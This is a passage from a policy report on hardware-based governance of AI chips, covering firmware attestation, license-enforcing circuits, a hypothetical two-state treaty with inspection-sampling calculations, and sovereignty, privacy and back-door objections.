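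That definition does not require a chip to attest its firmware. Attestation would matter if the department chose a mechanism that runs in firmware, since an owner might replace that firmware. "Attestation" has a second meaning in this debate. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" as one way to comply, which presumably means written statements by companies, not signed measurements.

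The chip industry disputes whether the bill's demands are realistic. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. By the end of November NVIDIA was requiring a form of tracking from some of its own customers. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, but it doesn't show that tracking can withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

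Rehman rightly points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

### Proposals for stronger rules

Several proposals would have AI chips enforce rules as well as attest their firmware. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module for every data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date and, where a license is required, the license is current. The firmware could then limit how the owner uses the chip, and remote attestation would let an outsider confirm which firmware is running. Because the module would reject outdated firmware, an owner couldn't avoid a new rule by skipping the update.

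CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the necessary features, but that their makers had rarely designed them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix this. It suggested starting with firmware updates that add a simple license check to exported chips, then making the chips tamper-evident and inspecting them occasionally. The last step would be chips that resist tampering without inspections.

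*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, proposes a stricter design in which a separate secure processor checks each computation against rules in its firmware before the main chip may run it. Several governments jointly sign the firmware, so none can change the rules alone. If someone opens the enclosure, the device destroys itself, for example with a small incendiary charge. Attestation to outsiders matters less because the chip enforces the rules locally. The memo suggests that this design could make chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections unnecessary.

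That would require nearly perfect tamper protection. The memo rated the design's parts between levels 2 and 6 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness and gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms without working prototypes.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, are more cautious about what to build. They describe four uses for such mechanisms: verifying how much computation a training run used, which chips were connected to each other, where a chip is, and whether it has a license to operate. Some of these might need only new firmware or drivers on chips that already have secure boot or confidential computing. An outsider could then use attestation to check that the new firmware is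 installed. They don't give a single date for when the mechanisms will be ready. They list tamper resistance, privacy, cost and the variety of data-center designs as open problems, and want researchers to start now so that governments have these tools if they need them.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility. These are the ratings most relevant here:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
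| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Location from response times | Near-term |
| Remote attestation and licensing built on commercial hardware | Near-term |
| The same, resistant to a nation-state with the chip in hand | Requires R&D |
| Counting a chip's operations in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that start only after several parties sign | Speculative |

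The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari concludes that designers should aim to make treaty hardware tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes this approach with nuclear material. Its seals and inspections make it likely that somebody will notice diversion, but they don't make diversion impossible.

### Rules in silicon and rules in firmware

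A regulator could have a rule built permanently into the chip's circuits, or have it put in replaceable firmware and use attestation to check that the chip has that firmware.

| | Rule fixed in silicon | Rule in attested firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention or detection | Blocks forbidden use even if the chip never reports | Blocks it while the approved firmware runs; attestation detects other firmware |
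| Repairing a mistake | Usually requires new chips | Requires an update and new reports |
| Adapting to a new rule | Usually requires new chips | Requires an update |
| Dependence on the vendor | Mostly ends when the chip leaves the factory | Continues with every release |

Smuggled chips are the best argument for building rules into silicon. A smuggled chip's owner has no reason to install updates or answer a verifier, so a rule that depends on either will fail, but a rule fixed in the silicon stays with the chip. Petrie has designed small circuits that each control an essential part of the chip and stop it when a license runs out. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat circuits scattered across the whole chip, and the vendor couldn't quietly remove the rule in a later release.

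Permanence also means that a bad rule can't be corrected. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows roughly a thousandfold during a chip's five-year working life, so a limit that seemed generous at design time could soon block routine work. A flaw in the cryptography would be worse. Petrie's circuits check elliptic-curve signatures against public keys fixed in the chip. If someone learned to forge those signatures, every chip would accept false licenses, and no update could prevent it.

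Firmware can correct such mistakes and can reach chips that customers already own. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips are in use. A rule built into new silicon would therefore take about five and a half to eight years to become widespread. Attested firmware also produces evidence, so a regulator would at least notice a chip that stops sending valid reports, but might never find out that an owner had disabled a fixed circuit in a laboratory.

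In return, the regulator keeps depending on the vendor for each release and has to act on missing and failed reports.

The two approaches can be combined. In CNAS's design, the permanent part only has to reject outdated firmware and expired licenses, while the rules stay in firmware. Petrie's circuits are similarly flexible, because a regulator can change the conditions for getting a license without changing the circuit. Both designs are still vulnerable to a flaw in the permanent part, but a smaller permanent part is less likely to contain one.

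### A two-state agreement for 10,000 chips

Suppose two states, North and South, agree to limit the size of their training runs. North declares 10,000 AI chips, which must run firmware that enforces the limit, and South checks them. The same terms apply to South's chips. A company in South makes both states' chips. The time limits and quotas below are illustrative.

**Root keys.** South could order the chipmaker to certify a false key and use it to frame North, so the states register each chip jointly. Inspectors from both states connect to the chip directly and check the maker's certificate. The chip then adds fresh random values to its identity, as OpenTitan does for a new owner, and keeps those values secret from everyone. Each state certifies the resulting public key under its own root key, which it keeps in its own territory. A report counts only if both certificates are valid. NVIDIA's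 current GPUs have no such second identity, so the states could only certify each GPU's existing key.

**Firmware approval.** Each state reads the source code, builds the firmware itself and signs the result if the hashes match. The chips reject any release without both signatures. Each state can therefore veto the other's changes, including urgent security fixes. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories as an open problem for schemes of this kind. Under this agreement, a state that wants to block a fix has 14 days to give a technical reason. If it gives none, refusing to sign is a breach.

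**Reporting.** Each chip reports once a day at a time South picks at random, for a total of about seven reports a minute across all the chips. South runs its own verifier, so an outage at the chipmaker doesn't stop the checks. Each chip also restarts fully once a week and reports again, so its boot measurements are never much more than a week old.

**Silence.** One missing report counts as neither a violation nor a pass.

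| Time since the last valid report | What follows |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | South asks again |
| 1 to 3 days | North explains the gap and says where the chip is |
| More than 3 days | Inspectors may see the chip within 48 hours |
| North can't or won't show the chip | South treats it as a violation |

The grace period gives North some room to cheat. If 100 chips go silent for three days, North gains 7,200 unmonitored chip-hours, or 0.03% of what all 10,000 chips could do in 90 days. If all 10,000 go silent together, it gains 720,000 chip-hours, or 3.3%. The agreement therefore also limits the number of silent chips to 200 at a time, and inspectors can come immediately if North exceeds that limit.

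### How many chips to inspect

Now suppose that North has altered 100 chips in a way that leaves their reports looking valid. Attestation alone won't find them, so South has to inspect chips in person. If it picks $n$ of the 10,000 at random, the chance of including at least one altered chip is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{9900}{n}}{\binom{10000}{n}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only unaltered chips. With 150 inspections, $P$ is about 78%, and with 300 it is about 95%. The result depends heavily on how many chips North altered:

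| Altered chips | 150 inspections | 300 inspections | 1,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 78% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well for catching large-scale cheating but poorly when only a few chips are altered. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 altered chips, South would have to inspect about 2,600. That may not be worthwhile, since 10 chips add little to a large training run. Finding them matters more if one extracted secret lets North fake reports for many chips.

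These figures assume that an inspection always reveals the alteration. If inspectors recognize only half of the altered chips they examine, 300 inspections have about a 78% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%. If North copied a chip's secret without leaving a mark, inspecting more chips won't reveal the copying.

Repeated visits make detection more likely. If the same 100 chips stay altered and South draws a new sample of 150 every quarter, the chance of finding at least one of them within a year is about 99.8%. North must not be able to predict or influence the sample. Each state could commit to a secret random number by publishing its hash. Once both hashes are published, the states would reveal their numbers and combine them to choose the chips. Inspectors should then arrive before North can swap or restore the chips.

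South can't use any of this to find chips that North never declared. It would need sales records and other evidence, such as a building's power use or its heat as seen by satellite. Ansari notes that power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from other large computations, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way.

### Sovereignty, privacy and back doors

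A state may refuse to let a foreign government control its computers. In July 2026, China objected to the plan to put the three chip bills into the U.S. defense act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Ansari regards the power to disable chips remotely as mainly a political obstacle, because whoever holds it has leverage over everyone who uses the chips.

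One reply is to share the power to shut chips off remotely, as in flexHEG's jointly signed firmware. Another is to leave that power out, as the agreement between North and South does, so that a violation leads to a diplomatic dispute rather than a data center shutdown. This answers much of the objection for a treaty that both sides chose to join, but little of it for a country whose companies must accept tracking as a condition of buying American chips.

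O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring could expose trade secrets or help governments watch their citizens. A firmware report reveals fairly little, mainly which chip it is and which firmware it has. The other data Fleet Intelligence collects is more sensitive. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and how busy the chips were. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change this. A regulator who only needs to know the firmware could collect just the attestation reports and leave the other data with the owner.

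The third objection is that any such mechanism is a back door. When it introduced Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. CNAS argues that its proposal needs no secret monitoring, because the owner knowingly proves a claim to the verifier.

This reply is convincing for attestation alone, because a signed list of hashes doesn't let the verifier run code on the chip or read its data. But a chip that stops when its operating license expires does have a kill switch, even if everyone knows about it. Someone who stole the licensing key could issue licenses to smugglers, and a government that controlled the key could shut down a rival's data centers by refusing to renew. Requiring several states to sign makes theft harder, but lets any one of them block renewal unless a majority of signatures is enough. Longer licenses would give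 the owner time to contest a refusal, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.
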